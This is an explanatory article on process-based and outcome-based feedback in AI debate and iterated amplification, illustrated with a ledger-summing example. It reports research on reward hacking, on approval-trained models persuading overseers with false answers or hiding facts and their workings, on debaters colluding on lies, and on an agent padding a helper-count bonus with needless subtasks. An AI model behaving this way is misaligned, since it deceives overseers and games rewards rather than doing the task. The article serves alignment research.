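# Process-based and outcome-based feedback in AI debate and iterated amplification

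## The two kinds of feedback and the two training schemes

Debate and iterated amplification are two methods for training AI systems on questions that people cannot check for themselves. Researchers at OpenAI published both in 2018. In each, a person supervises the training with help from the models being trained, in the hope that this help lets the person give sound feedback on answers they could not judge alone. It is less obvious whether the feedback applies to the answer, the reasoning that led to it, or some mixture. AI researchers now call feedback on the answer alone outcome-based and feedback on the reasoning alone process-based.

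### Questions the overseer cannot check

Training a model requires a signal of how well it is doing. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018), which introduced iterated amplification, sorts tasks by where that signal can come from. A program can compute it for a board game, and a person can supply it for image labelling. Neither works well for designing a transit system or setting economic policy, because one person cannot take in enough of the situation to tell a good proposal from a bad one, and waiting several years to see how the economy fares gives feedback far too slowly to learn from.

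The same difficulty arises in more ordinary tasks than economic policy. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives the example of an AI that writes legal contracts several thousand pages long. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to verify that one contract does what the client wanted, and training would require many of these checks. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) gives summaries of long documents, open-ended research and trade-offs between values as other examples of tasks with no answer key. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), training methods produce performance that rivals the best humans on tasks where a program can check the result, but models lag behind in creative writing and the design of scientific experiments.

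Developers can still train on the judgments of an overseer, the person or stand-in model that supplies the training signal. But overseers make systematic errors, and training teaches the model to exploit them. Raising the measured reward this way, instead of by doing the task better, is called reward hacking. Kenton and colleagues observed reward hacking when a weaker model graded a stronger model's mathematics. The reward kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. They could see the fall only because the problems had an answer key, which they had deliberately kept out of the training. The contract and the transit system have no answer key, so nobody could measure such a fall there.

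### Two definitions and a ledger

Outcome-based feedback is a training signal that depends only on the final answer or result. Process-based feedback is a training signal that depends on whether the steps leading to the answer are ones the overseer endorses. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the two into formulas. With $q$ for the question, $s_1, \dots, s_n$ for the steps and $a$ for the answer, they amount to

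$$R_{\text{outcome}} = V(q, a)$$

$$R_{\text{process}} = r_1(q, s_1) + r_2(q, s_1, s_2) + \dots + r_n(q, s_1, \dots, s_n)$$

The outcome reward $V$ is 1 if a checker accepts the answer and 0 if not, regardless of the steps. The process reward is the sum of a score $r_t$ for each step $s_t$, and each score can depend on the question and all the steps so far. Outcome rewards are easy to compute wherever a checker exists. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, lists them among the mainstream approaches for mathematics and code, with the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 as its example.

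The terms "process-based" and "outcome-based" are fairly recent. Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) set them out in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a blog post for Ought, a research organisation that was then building an AI research assistant. They wrote that process-based systems rest on "human-understandable task decompositions, with direct supervision of reasoning steps", and outcome-based systems on end-to-end optimisation with supervision of final results. They claimed little originality and gave most of the credit to Paul Christiano, the lead author of the amplification paper, and Jonathan Uesato of DeepMind. Later that year, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) published *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, which they believed was the first empirical paper on the distinction. They attributed the distinction to Ought's post and "informal discussion". Researchers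 had made the underlying comparison before these terms were in use, when they taught neural networks to sort lists of numbers by training some only on the final answer and others on every step of the procedure.

A small ledger shows the difference. It has eight entries:

3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1, 8

Suppose a model has to add up the eight entries in a ledger. It splits the ledger in half and reports 16 for the first four entries, 20 for the last four and 36 for the whole. The true half-totals are 17 and 19, so the errors cancel and the total is right. The answer passes under outcome-based feedback, which covers only the total, but fails under process-based feedback at the first half-total.

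Uesato and colleagues call it a trace error when the final answer is correct but at least one written step is not. One of their problems asks how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. Their model reached the right answer, 12, but wrote that "there are 2 days in a day" along the way. They picked this example because it was especially bad, but trace errors are not limited to simple arithmetic. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) tested a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, after training it on outcome reward. The test was AIME 2024, an American high-school math competition, and a problem counted as solved if any of N attempts reached the right final answer. That score kept rising with N. When an attempt also needed sound reasoning to count, the score was much lower and seemed to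 level off as N approached 64.

The errors in the ledger cancelled only by luck. Uesato and colleagues point out that a wrong step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, so feedback on answers indirectly does a lot to encourage correct steps. They expect a larger difference between the two kinds of feedback in other domains, where a bad step can improve the measured outcome. For instance, manipulating users may raise the satisfaction they report.

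### A score for each step may still be outcome-based

Feedback can score every step and still be outcome-based. The formula above doesn't show this difference because it doesn't specify where the scores $r_t$ come from. Uesato and colleagues trained reward models (models that learn to predict a score, for use in place of a human grader) on two sets of labels, both of which labeled every step. In one set, each step's label recorded whether the whole solution ended in the right answer. In the other, human annotators looked for the first major mistake, and every step from that point on counted as incorrect. Under the two rules, the ledger looks like this:

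| Reported step | True value | Label taken from the final total | Label taken from the steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half: 16 | 17 | correct | incorrect |
| Second half: 20 | 19 | correct | incorrect |
| Total: 36 | 36 | correct | incorrect |

The labels in the third column are outcome-based, even though there are three of them. A model trained on them would receive credit for the false half-total of 16. The labels in the fourth column are process-based, and they mark the true total as bad because it was computed from false half-totals. An overseer could instead judge each step on what it was given, in which case the last step would pass, since 16 and 20 do make 36. Both rules count as process-based feedback, but a model would learn somewhat different things from each.

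A system's structure also doesn't determine whether it is process-based or outcome-based. Ought gives the example of MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and shogi at expert level. MuZero has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the game world. But training adjusts all three together to raise the expected reward, so the "world model" need not represent the game in a way people can interpret.

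Stuhlmüller and Byun therefore describe a spectrum, and they expect most systems to end up between its ends. For a system that answers questions by searching the web, developers at the outcome end train a single network to map questions to answers. At the process end, they train separate networks to write search queries, pull relevant extracts from the results and condense long answers, each on human demonstrations or feedback for that one job. WebGPT, an earlier question-answering system, falls in between because it keeps the separate stages but learns whatever search strategy leads to highly rated final answers, even if people wouldn't find the queries sensible.

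*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training agents through approval of single actions, later divided the spectrum more finely. It ranks six ways of giving each action an approval score by how much the score depends on what the action leads to. In the most cautious, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves an action only if it would help them do so. In a looser version, the overseer assumes the agent will continue the task and judges how useful the action looks without seeing what the agent does next. Further along, the agent plays the task out in a simulator and the overseer scores the action by the result. At the far end, the agent plays the task out in the real environment and the overseer computes the score from the final reward, which amounts to ordinary outcome-based training.

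The overseer sees a reasoning trace, meaning the steps a model writes out on the way to its answer, and this may differ from the computation that produced the answer. The model with the ledger could have added all eight numbers correctly in one pass and then written down two half-totals it never used. Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, argues that developers can plan to approve what the model prints but can only hope that the printout shows what the model is actually doing. He also found that people use the term in two senses. Ought's sense, as he reads it, is mainly about limiting hidden computation between readable steps. In the sense he attributes to the writer Holden Karnofsky, a model may think unseen for hours, as long as it has no contact with the outside world during that time and training never uses the results of its approved actions. Both senses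 fit the definition above, but a "step" in the first is a line of reasoning, while in the second it may be an afternoon's work that ends in a proposed email.

### Debate and amplification

In debate, two models, typically copies of the same one, answer a question and then argue before a judge, who gives one verdict on who won. The game is zero-sum. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) rests the scheme on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in such a game. If the claim holds, the judge can be much weaker than the debaters. For the contract of several thousand pages, the judge does not read it all. The opposing model looks for a flaw and shows the judge the few relevant lines, and the judge only has to decide whether they really are a flaw. Most of the arguments that bear on the question never come up, and the one line of dispute that two strong opponents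 choose to pursue serves as evidence about the rest.

In iterated amplification, the overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones (decomposition), passing these to copies of the model, and combining their answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better helper for the next, harder question. Christiano and colleagues imagine asking what the largest risks are in carrying out a hundred-page design document. A person who could not keep the whole document in mind might still break the question into parts about smaller and smaller pieces of it, down to isolated facts. The only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the person splits the question and combines the answers.

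Debate has been tested far more than iterated amplification. By August 2026, Kenton and colleagues had used debate to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. In October 2025, *Human-AI Complementarity* still listed iterated amplification among the techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei came up with debate while trying to understand amplification better, and their paper compares the two. They say the schemes are approximately equivalent but the match is "far from exact". The first difference they name is that feedback is "about the whole game" in debate and "per step" in amplification, though they add that designers can adjust such features in either direction.

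Debate and amplification do not divide neatly into an outcome-based scheme and a process-based one, although the remark, put in the vocabulary of 2022, seems to divide them that way. The judge in a debate gives a verdict on the whole game, but the game consists largely of reasoning, which the judge reads before ruling. Feedback on each step is not necessarily feedback on reasoning either, as the third column of the ledger table shows. In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, however, the judge reads a solution and a critique of it, then rules on whether the final answer is correct, whatever the quality of the reasoning. In amplification, the model learns to reproduce an answer at each step. How far the contrast between the two schemes holds therefore depends on what each of them rewards.

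## What amplification rewards at each step

Iterated amplification trains two models on different kinds of feedback. One is trained on examples of a person splitting questions and combining the answers, and learns to do the same. The other learns to answer questions using only the finished answers as training data. "Reward" is used loosely here, because both models in the 2018 version learn by imitation and neither receives a score.

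### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the human expert and X for the model they want to train. H working with several copies of X forms the combined system $\text{Amplify}^H(X)$, and X learns from its answers. A person can't take part in every training example, so another model, H', learns to do H's part. Four processes run in parallel:

1. H answers questions with help from X. For a question $Q$, H asks a subquestion $Q_1$ and X returns an answer $A_1$. After $k$ rounds of this, H gives a final answer $A$. The system stores the whole transcript, $(Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k, A)$.
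2. H' learns from the transcripts to predict what H did, meaning each subquestion and the final answer. The subanswers come from X, so H' doesn't have to predict them.
3. H' takes H's place and answers many more questions with help from X. The system keeps only each question and its final answer.
4. X learns to give those answers when it receives the questions directly.

In each example, H or H' splits a question once, and X answers the pieces directly. A whole tree of questions builds up only over the course of training, because X's answers to the pieces reflect what it learned from earlier splits.

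Take the ledger again, with its entries 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8. Suppose H halves any stretch of entries, asks for the total of each half and adds the two, and simply reads the ledger when only one entry is left. The full tree has 7 splits, each with its addition, and 8 readings of single entries. That makes 15 questions, each with an answer for X to learn. One path from the bottom of the tree to the top looks like this:

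| Question | H's subquestions | X's subanswers | H's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total of entries 1–2? | Entry 1? Entry 2? | 3, 5 | 8 |
| Total of entries 1–4? | Total of 1–2? Total of 3–4? | 8, 9 | 17 |
| Total of entries 1–8? | Total of 1–4? Total of 5–8? | 17, 19 | 36 |

X starts out answering at random. H can read a single entry without help, so those are the first correct answers X can learn. Once X gives single entries correctly, H can use them to total two entries correctly and X can learn those totals, and so on up to 36 entries. At each step, X imitates H working with X's help, which is slightly better than X alone.

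The 2018 experiments handled the lowest level slightly differently. When H asked about a single fact, an external source immediately returned the correct answer, without involving X. Under that rule, X would have 7 pairs to learn in the ledger, and the 8 readings would be given facts.

Nobody compares any of these answers with the true total. If X's answer for the first two entries were 7, H would add 7 and 9 and record 16 for the first half, which X would then learn. This mistake goes away only when X learns the correct answer for the first two entries, which H gets by adding 3 and 5. After X learns 8, the target for the first half becomes 17.

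### Steps for H', answers for X

Written as losses, which training tries to make small, the two learning processes amount to

$$L_{H'} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \log p_{H'}(Q_i \mid Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_{i-1}, A_{i-1}) - \log p_{H'}(A \mid Q, Q_1, A_1, \dots, Q_k, A_k)$$

$$L_X = -\log p_X(A \mid Q)$$

Each term is small when the model gives a high probability to what H, or H' in H's place, actually did. The loss for H' has a term for every subquestion. Suppose H' asked for the total of the odd-numbered entries, 10, and the total of the even-numbered ones, 26. It would still arrive at 36, but its loss would be high because H doesn't split ledgers that way. This is process-based feedback, given by demonstration. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification*, a short public summary of the method, describes the person's job in the same terms: people demonstrate how to split a task and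 supply neither labelled data nor a reward function. (A designer could also train the questioner to hunt for X's mistakes instead of copying H, which moves the scheme toward debate.)

The loss for X contains only the question and the answer, so X may add the entries from left to right or look for pairs that make ten. Christiano and colleagues describe the decomposition as an artifact that training discards and expect that X may solve the task "in a totally different way", perhaps with heuristics that treat the problem as a whole. They also think the method needs this freedom, since solving the pieces of an interesting problem separately is often much less efficient than solving it all at once.

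So amplification supervises the process of the whole tree but gives X only answer-level feedback at each node. For example, the model that reported 16, 20 and 36 gave a total that matches the target. But "what do the first four entries add up to?" is also a training question, with a target of 17, so training penalizes the model's answer of 16. This corrects the false half-total without anyone looking at how X reached 36. Training can't do the same for a half-total that X computes internally and never gives as an answer.

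The correction therefore depends on which questions the system is trained on. Christiano and colleagues require the training questions to include every subquestion that comes up in the splitting, as well as the questions people care about, and they leave it to the system's designer to arrange this.

Amplification also doesn't reward an answer to a subquestion for its effect on the main answer. X gains nothing from giving a false half-total that happens to make the final total right, because each copy of X learns from the target for its own question. Christiano and colleagues call this the largest conceptual difference from debate, where the model that answers a subquestion is also defending an answer to the main question.

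A later result gives another reason to train on each question separately. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of learning from the same worked solutions. One model read the entire trace before predicting each next word. The other opened a fresh context for every subproblem and passed back only the answer. On problems like those in training, the full-trace model caught up once it had enough data. But its accuracy collapsed on traces slightly longer than those in training, while the model with separate contexts stayed accurate.

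Copying caused part of the trouble. If an inner result stays visible in the trace and happens to equal the final answer throughout training, the model learns to repeat it instead of working out the answer. Yang and colleagues prove that a model can predict whole traces perfectly on the training distribution and still fail when given one of the subproblems alone, so training on every step of a trace doesn't guarantee that the model has learned the steps. In amplification, X never receives the trace and can't take this shortcut, but it does read the whole ledger and might find other shortcuts there.

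### Imitation or approval

X doesn't have to learn by imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications they would instead derive a reward from the combined system and train X to maximise it. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the aim as finding the answer that the amplified overseer approves of most. For a question $Q$ and candidate answers $a$, that is

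$$a^* = \arg\max_a \ \text{Amplify}^H(X)\big(\text{“How good is answer } a \text{ to } Q\text{?”}\big)$$

Under imitation, H and the copies of X produce their own answer, and X's loss depends on how far its answer is from theirs. Under approval, X submits an answer, and H rates it with help from the copies. Both signals depend only on the answer, so both are outcome-based at each node by the definitions used here. But they train X toward quite different behavior. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes what each would lead to if training were perfect.

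With perfect imitation, X would answer every question exactly as H would with X's help. That help would itself be what H would say with X's help, and so on. The result is an enormous tree of people consulting each other, which Paul Christiano named HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". For the ledger, the tree would be seven people who each add two numbers and eight who each read one. HCH is a way to reason about the method. Nobody could build it, because perfect imitation would take unlimited data, an unlimited model and unlimited training time.

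HCH is attractive for safety because the limit contains only people. Its safety then depends on who they are and what they do, which the designers can at least try to control. Hubinger grants that the people may carry out a bad policy, by accident or on purpose, and a large tree can contain a flaw that no one in it notices. HCH may also be unable to solve some problems, if they need flashes of insight that people working on small pieces could not reproduce.

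HCH is a fixed point of amplification, meaning that amplifying it gives back the same thing. A reader of Paul Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) pointed out in a comment that the process probably has many fixed points, some of them weird. For example, if H passes every question on unchanged and copies down the reply, any answer reproduces itself, and a ledger total of 5 is as stable as 36. The ledger method avoids this because every split makes the question smaller, until H reads an entry directly. For questions that don't divide so neatly, there is no guarantee that splitting will lead to questions H can answer directly.

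Training models to maximise approval produces a different tree, in which people alternate with models. The newest model maximises the approval of a person who consults an older model, which was trained the same way with a person who consulted a still older one. Hubinger thinks it would be quite hard to guarantee that such a tree is safe. It contains many models, each trained on a different overseer's approval, and any of them may be gaming that approval.

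Imitation and approval reward different things because the overseer sees X's answer at different times. Suppose the question is whether a long contract exposes the client to unlimited liability. Under imitation, H and the copies of X search the contract and settle on an answer, which X's own answer can't influence. If they miss the relevant clause, X learns their mistake. Under approval, X submits "no" with a fluent explanation, which can influence where H looks and how hard. A false answer that persuades H gets as much reward as a true one. Hubinger warns that a model with this incentive could become more prone to deception and more likely to hide facts from the overseer. It might also obscure its own workings if the overseer inspects them.

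Imitation doesn't remove every such incentive. H uses X's subanswers to produce the answers that X will later have to imitate. As Hubinger notes, a model that chose its answers for their consequences might keep them simple, and so less useful, to make H easier to predict.

People can often recognise a good idea they could not have come up with, so rewarding approval lets X offer arguments that no person in HCH would have found. X may also learn more per example from ratings than from its distance to a reference answer. But approval also lets X offer ideas that sound compelling and don't work when someone tries them. If those ideas take a long time to fail, approval will seem to work better than it does.

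Hubinger also mentions a version in between, in which the person decides what they would have answered before seeing X's answer, and then gives approval according to how close X came. The limit can then be HCH again, but X no longer gets credit for an answer better than the person's own.

### The 2018 experiments

The original experiments used imitation, and they used small networks on artificial problems, years before anyone could have tried the idea with a capable language model. Christiano and colleagues chose five tasks with exact answers:

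- apply a shuffling of 64 items repeatedly, up to 63 times, and say where an item ends up
- work out a variable defined through a chain of up to 64 assignments
- add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern with wildcards
- find the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links
- find which labelled point a given point connects to in a set of separate trees

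A hard-coded program replaced the human expert. For the wildcard task, it worked much as in the ledger. It filled the first wildcard with 0 and then with 1, asked for the sum in each case, and added the results. A pattern with six wildcards covers 64 values, so the full tree has 63 additions.

The shortest-path program could improve X's answers without a reliable answer to start from. To find the first stop on a route, it took a suggestion from X and sometimes drew a random neighbouring point as an alternative. If only one of the two was next to the starting point, it returned that one. If both were, it used X's estimates of their distances to the destination and returned the closer one. Each round therefore gave X a slightly better answer to learn from than its own guess.

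X learned all five tasks, though it needed somewhat more training steps than a model trained directly on correct answers. It also used about twice as much computation per question, because the system generated each target with between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H'. The program that stood in for the expert H answered between 6,000 queries (for the chain of assignments) and 24,000 (for the shortest path), while direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. X was always a little less accurate than the combined system it imitated, and accuracy fell slightly with each level of the tree, since an answer higher up depends on several lower down.

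These results support the claim that a training signal can build up from small questions without anyone labelling the large ones. They also fit the expectation that learning to split a question takes fewer examples than learning to answer it, although Christiano and colleagues expected realistic tasks to need many more examples. Because a program split the questions, the experiments did not test whether people can split real questions usefully. They measured accuracy, so they also do not show what procedure X had learned.

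### Language models that split questions

Later work applied parts of the scheme to language models, usually splitting tasks without the distillation step. *Iterated Decomposition* (Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues, 2023) describes how Ought improved question answering in its research assistant. A developer writes a short program of language-model calls and runs it on questions with known answers. When the final answer is wrong, the developer checks a record of every call to find the step that failed, rewrites that step, often by splitting it further, and repeats the cycle.

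The starting point in each case was a program that picked the most relevant paragraph of a research paper and answered from it. On questions held back for testing, accuracy rose as follows:

| Task | Starting program | Final program | Test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did a medical trial use a placebo? | 71% | 98% | 48 |
| What was the placebo? | 25% | 65% | 20 |
| How well did participants follow the treatment? | 53% | 70% | 135 |
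| Questions about language-processing papers | 38% | 69% | 100 |

The gains are large, even allowing for the 20 test answers behind the placebo descriptions. They came mostly from making better use of long papers. In the third task, 80% of the starting program's errors were false claims that the paper didn't mention something, and every one of those came from picking the wrong paragraph.

The records also showed that a sensible-looking step can contribute almost nothing. To decide whether a trial used a placebo, Reppert and colleagues had based the program's steps on their own reasoning, first listing the groups in the trial and then asking whether one of them received a placebo. Almost all the improvement came from a cruder part of the program, which checked each paragraph separately for an answer and combined the results. A keyword search did nearly as well, at 94%, but described the placebo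 correctly only 10% of the time.

This is process-based supervision in that a person inspects the steps and decides how they should go. But the developer always had the correct answer, and used wrong final answers to choose which steps to inspect. The method therefore hasn't been tested on the case amplification was meant for, where nobody has an answer key. It has an advantage over the distilled X because the steps remain in use after development. Reppert and colleagues point out that if one call writes out some reasoning and a second call has only that text to answer from, the reasoning must have played a part in the answer. A single model's chain of thought doesn't guarantee this. Keeping the steps is expensive, and Reppert and colleagues list distillation among the ways to reduce the cost.

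Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let the model do the splitting itself. Their system stores a long text outside the model, and the model writes code to look at parts of it and to call itself, or a smaller model, on those parts. This is mainly a way to run an existing model without training it. On a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a long list, GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text directly, 58 with one level of calls, and 76 with three levels.

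Zhang and colleagues trained two small models to work this way. For the first, they collected 2,250 attempts by a much larger model at 750 long-document tasks. They threw out the attempts that scored exactly zero or ended after one turn, which left 1,072. They then trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to imitate each turn of the top-level model in those attempts. Its results on four other benchmarks improved by a median of 28%.

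Nobody judged whether the steps were sound, so the training signal only looks process-based because the small model copies steps one at a time. A script repaired common formatting mistakes, and otherwise an attempt stayed in the training set if its final answer earned any credit. The second model, Qwen3-4B, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward that a program could check, which is outcome-based feedback in the ordinary sense. Amplification keeps the answers and discards how the problem was split. Training Qwen3-8B did nearly the opposite, because it taught the model to split problems and didn't change how the pieces were answered.

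A more recent experiment mixes the two kinds of feedback within one example. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) describes training two 27-billion-parameter models on chains of made-up tasks, in which the model should solve one task and hand the rest to a fresh copy of itself. A teacher model solved the tasks, and scripted turns then showed the hand-off. The designers therefore specified each step of the hand-off but selected the teacher's solutions mostly by their answers. Of the 2,479 distinct dialogues in the training set, 2,277 were included because the teacher's answer had passed an automatic check. The other 202 showed the teacher stopping correctly after two failed attempts.

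The closest recent relative of answer-level feedback at every node comes from Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. They use reinforcement learning to train an agent that can launch copies of itself on subtasks, with a separate reward for each copy:

$$R = s + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_j$$

Here $s$ is the copy's success on its own task, between 0 and 1, and $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the successes of the copies it launched directly. $\lambda$ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.4 and the agent reports the correct ledger total, 36, after its helpers return 16 and 20, both wrong. The agent gets 1 instead of the maximum 1.4, and each helper gets 0. If reward depended only on the total, all three would get full credit.

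Gandhi and colleagues tested this difference in a crafting game where a program could check every subtask. When they set $\lambda$ to 0, so that each copy's reward depended only on its own task, the agent succeeded on 89% of test problems. When every copy received the top-level agent's reward instead, it succeeded on 79%. The game is a favourable case, because subtasks elsewhere are seldom so easy to check. They didn't repeat the comparison in their experiments on long transcripts and web research, where another language model had to judge the subtasks.

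Another version of the reward gave a bonus for the number of successful helpers instead of the success rate. The agent began launching many helpers on easy, unnecessary subtasks, and its success on the real tasks fell sharply after about 40 training steps. Each of those subtasks had a correct answer, so checking the answers did not reveal the problem. In the 2018 version of amplification, H' receives no such bonus because it learns which questions to ask by copying H.

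## What a debate verdict rewards

In debate, an exchange of claims and objections ends in a single verdict, and the debaters' reward depends only on who won, whereas amplification gives every subquestion its own training target. Versions of debate differ in what the judge has to rule on, and this determines whether the reward acts as feedback on the answer or on the reasoning.

### The rules of the game

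Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The winner gains what the loser loses, so each debater tries to maximise its chance of winning.

The debate is only for training. Once the model is in use, it can stop after step 2 and give its answer. The scheme therefore works only if a model that learns to win debates also learns to open with good answers. Neither debater has to defend a lie, since each picks its own answer.

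The zero-sum reward gives each debater a reason to expose the other, and the judge relies on this. Irving and colleagues point out that if both debaters were rewarded whenever both appeared honest, they could collude on lies that sound consistent.

If lying is harder than refuting a lie, as the 2018 paper claims, the best strategy for both debaters should be to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question, and recent evidence suggests that the answer depends on the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compared debate with letting one model argue its case alone, and found that debate gave better results only when the judge was above a certain level of capability.

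### Why one line of argument can be enough

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller can't go to Bali because their passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks.

The judge's opinion may flip at each turn. After Alice's objection, a judge who had never heard of expedited passports would choose Alaska. So the debate should end when one debater sees no way of changing the judge's mind and gives up, not when the judge feels ready to decide.

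The full case for the best destination is a huge tree of places, objections and replies. The debate follows one path through it. Alice could have objected to Bali's prices or weather, but she raised the passport problem. If she is a strong player, that was her best objection, so once Bob has answered it, the judge can infer that her other objections would have failed too.

This inference needs some unusual rules. If Alice had used her second turn to switch to Hawaii, she should lose, because switching concedes that Bali beats Alaska. A debater also needs to find a flaw in only one of the opponent's arguments to win. Competitive debaters lose points for leaving any argument unanswered, but under that rule each exchange would have to cover many branches of the tree.

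Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments with people at OpenAI, told the podcast host Daniel Filan in 2021 that a win is evidence for an answer only if the other debater raised the relevant criticisms. If Bob doesn't know about expedited passports, Alaska wins and the judge learns little about Bali.

The 2018 paper tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The debaters saw the whole image, and one always had to name the right digit and the other a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels to the judge, and the winner was the debater whose digit the judge rated more likely.

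| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The liar had to commit to a wrong digit in advance, but the win rates assume that it picked the best of the nine possible lies. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%. Committing to an answer early greatly reduces the number of arguments the other side has to prepare for.

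This was a favourable test. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't lie about them. They also didn't learn anything; a search program picked their moves by testing thousands of continuations on the judge itself. The results show that well-chosen evidence from two opponents can help a judge who sees very little, but they give almost no information about arguments in words.

### A debate about the ledger

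Debaters can divide a question with many parts as they go. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the task of counting the prime numbers in a huge range. The same method works for the ledger with entries 3, 5, 2, 7, 4, 6, 1 and 8.

Suppose Alice claims the total is 40. She has to say how much comes from each half, and Bob says which half he disputes. She then splits that half in the same way.

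| Claim in dispute | Alice's split | True values | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries 1–8 total 40 | 17 and 23 | 17 and 19 | 23 |
| Entries 5–8 total 23 | 14 and 9 | 10 and 9 | 14 |
| Entries 5–6 total 14 | 4 and 10 | 4 and 6 | 10 |

The judge looks at entry 6, sees a 6 where Alice said 10, and Bob wins.

Alice can't escape by splitting the numbers differently. Writing $\hat{T}$ for her total, $\hat{L}$ and $\hat{R}$ for her two halves, and the same letters without hats for the true values, the errors must satisfy

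$$\hat{T} - T = (\hat{L} - L) + (\hat{R} - R)$$

as long as her halves add up to her total, which the judge can check. If the total is wrong, at least one half is wrong too. Here her original error of 4 passes down intact from 40 to 23, 14 and finally 10. She could spread it over both halves, but that would only give Bob more false figures to choose from. If she had said 36 and split it correctly every time, Bob would have had no winning reply.

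Each round halves the disputed part of the ledger, so a ledger with $2^d$ entries takes $d$ rounds. For about a million entries, the judge would check 20 additions and read one entry. Bob has to do far more work, because at every split he needs to know which half is wrong. If he disputed the 17 in the first round, Alice could answer truthfully from then on and win with a total of 40.

### What the judge rules on

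Bob wins the debate over the total of 40 however the judge's instructions are worded, because both the answer and the figure he disputed are wrong. But suppose Alice gives the correct total, 36, and supports it with halves of 16 and 20. Bob disputes the 16. She splits it into 8 and 8, and he disputes the second 8. She says entries 3 and 4 are 2 and 6, but the judge looks at entry 4 and sees a 7.

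Alice wins if the verdict is about the final answer, since the ledger does add up to 36, but Bob wins if it is about whether the disputed claim holds. A judge who scored every turn would credit Alice for the total, mark down each of her splits, and credit Bob for his three objections.

Under the definitions used here, a verdict on the final answer is outcome-based feedback, and a score for the quality of each turn is process-based. A verdict on the disputed claim mixes the two, because the reward depends on a step in the reasoning, but only the one where the debate ended.

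In the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the judge rules on the final answer, with one exception. The judge should count a solution as incorrect if it cites an advanced result without proving it, so a right answer can lose because of how Alice supported it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that ruling on the final answer makes the judge's job harder and gives up some of debate's theoretical advantage, since working out an answer is much harder than confirming that one step is wrong. In the debate over 16 and 20, Bob has proved that Alice's argument is broken, but the judge still doesn't know whether 36 is right. To find out, the judge would have to add up the ledger, which is work the debate was supposed to spare the judge.

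A judge who rules on the disputed claim avoids this problem but will sometimes penalise a correct answer. Alice could have avoided the penalty by giving halves of 17 and 19, so in this case the rule encourages a correct answer with sound support. The rule is harsher on a model that knows the answer but has no argument the judge could follow.

The instructions that Irving and colleagues suggest fall in between. Their sample wording gives the win to the debater "who said the most useful true thing." They also propose that the judge punish misleading statements that the other debater exposes, even if this leaves the original question unanswered.

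Other designs assign debaters their positions. In the single-judge debates of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each debater receives one of two opposing statements and has to defend it for three rounds without conceding. The verdict can show how well a debater argued, but using it as a training reward couldn't teach a model to choose the right answer, because the model never chooses one.

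### Ruling on the last dispute

*Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of debate in which the last disputed claim decides the outcome. The researchers had started with free-form debates between people about physics problems. The dishonest debaters often evaded challenges by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them or changing the subject, and the judges lost track of which objections still needed an answer.

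Their new rules force the debate to narrow. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four short claims, and each can object to the other's. A debater who receives an objection either concedes or challenges it. One challenged objection becomes the topic of the next round. When no challenged objections remain, or the debate reaches its maximum depth, the judge decides whether the last claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection or without it. The winner of that round wins the debate.

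In one example, a debater claims that there are 9 primes up to 20. The dispute narrows to whether there are 5 primes up to 10, and then to whether there are 2 between 5 and 10. There is only one, 7, so the claim fails. The judge may read the earlier rounds for context but never has to count the primes up to 20.

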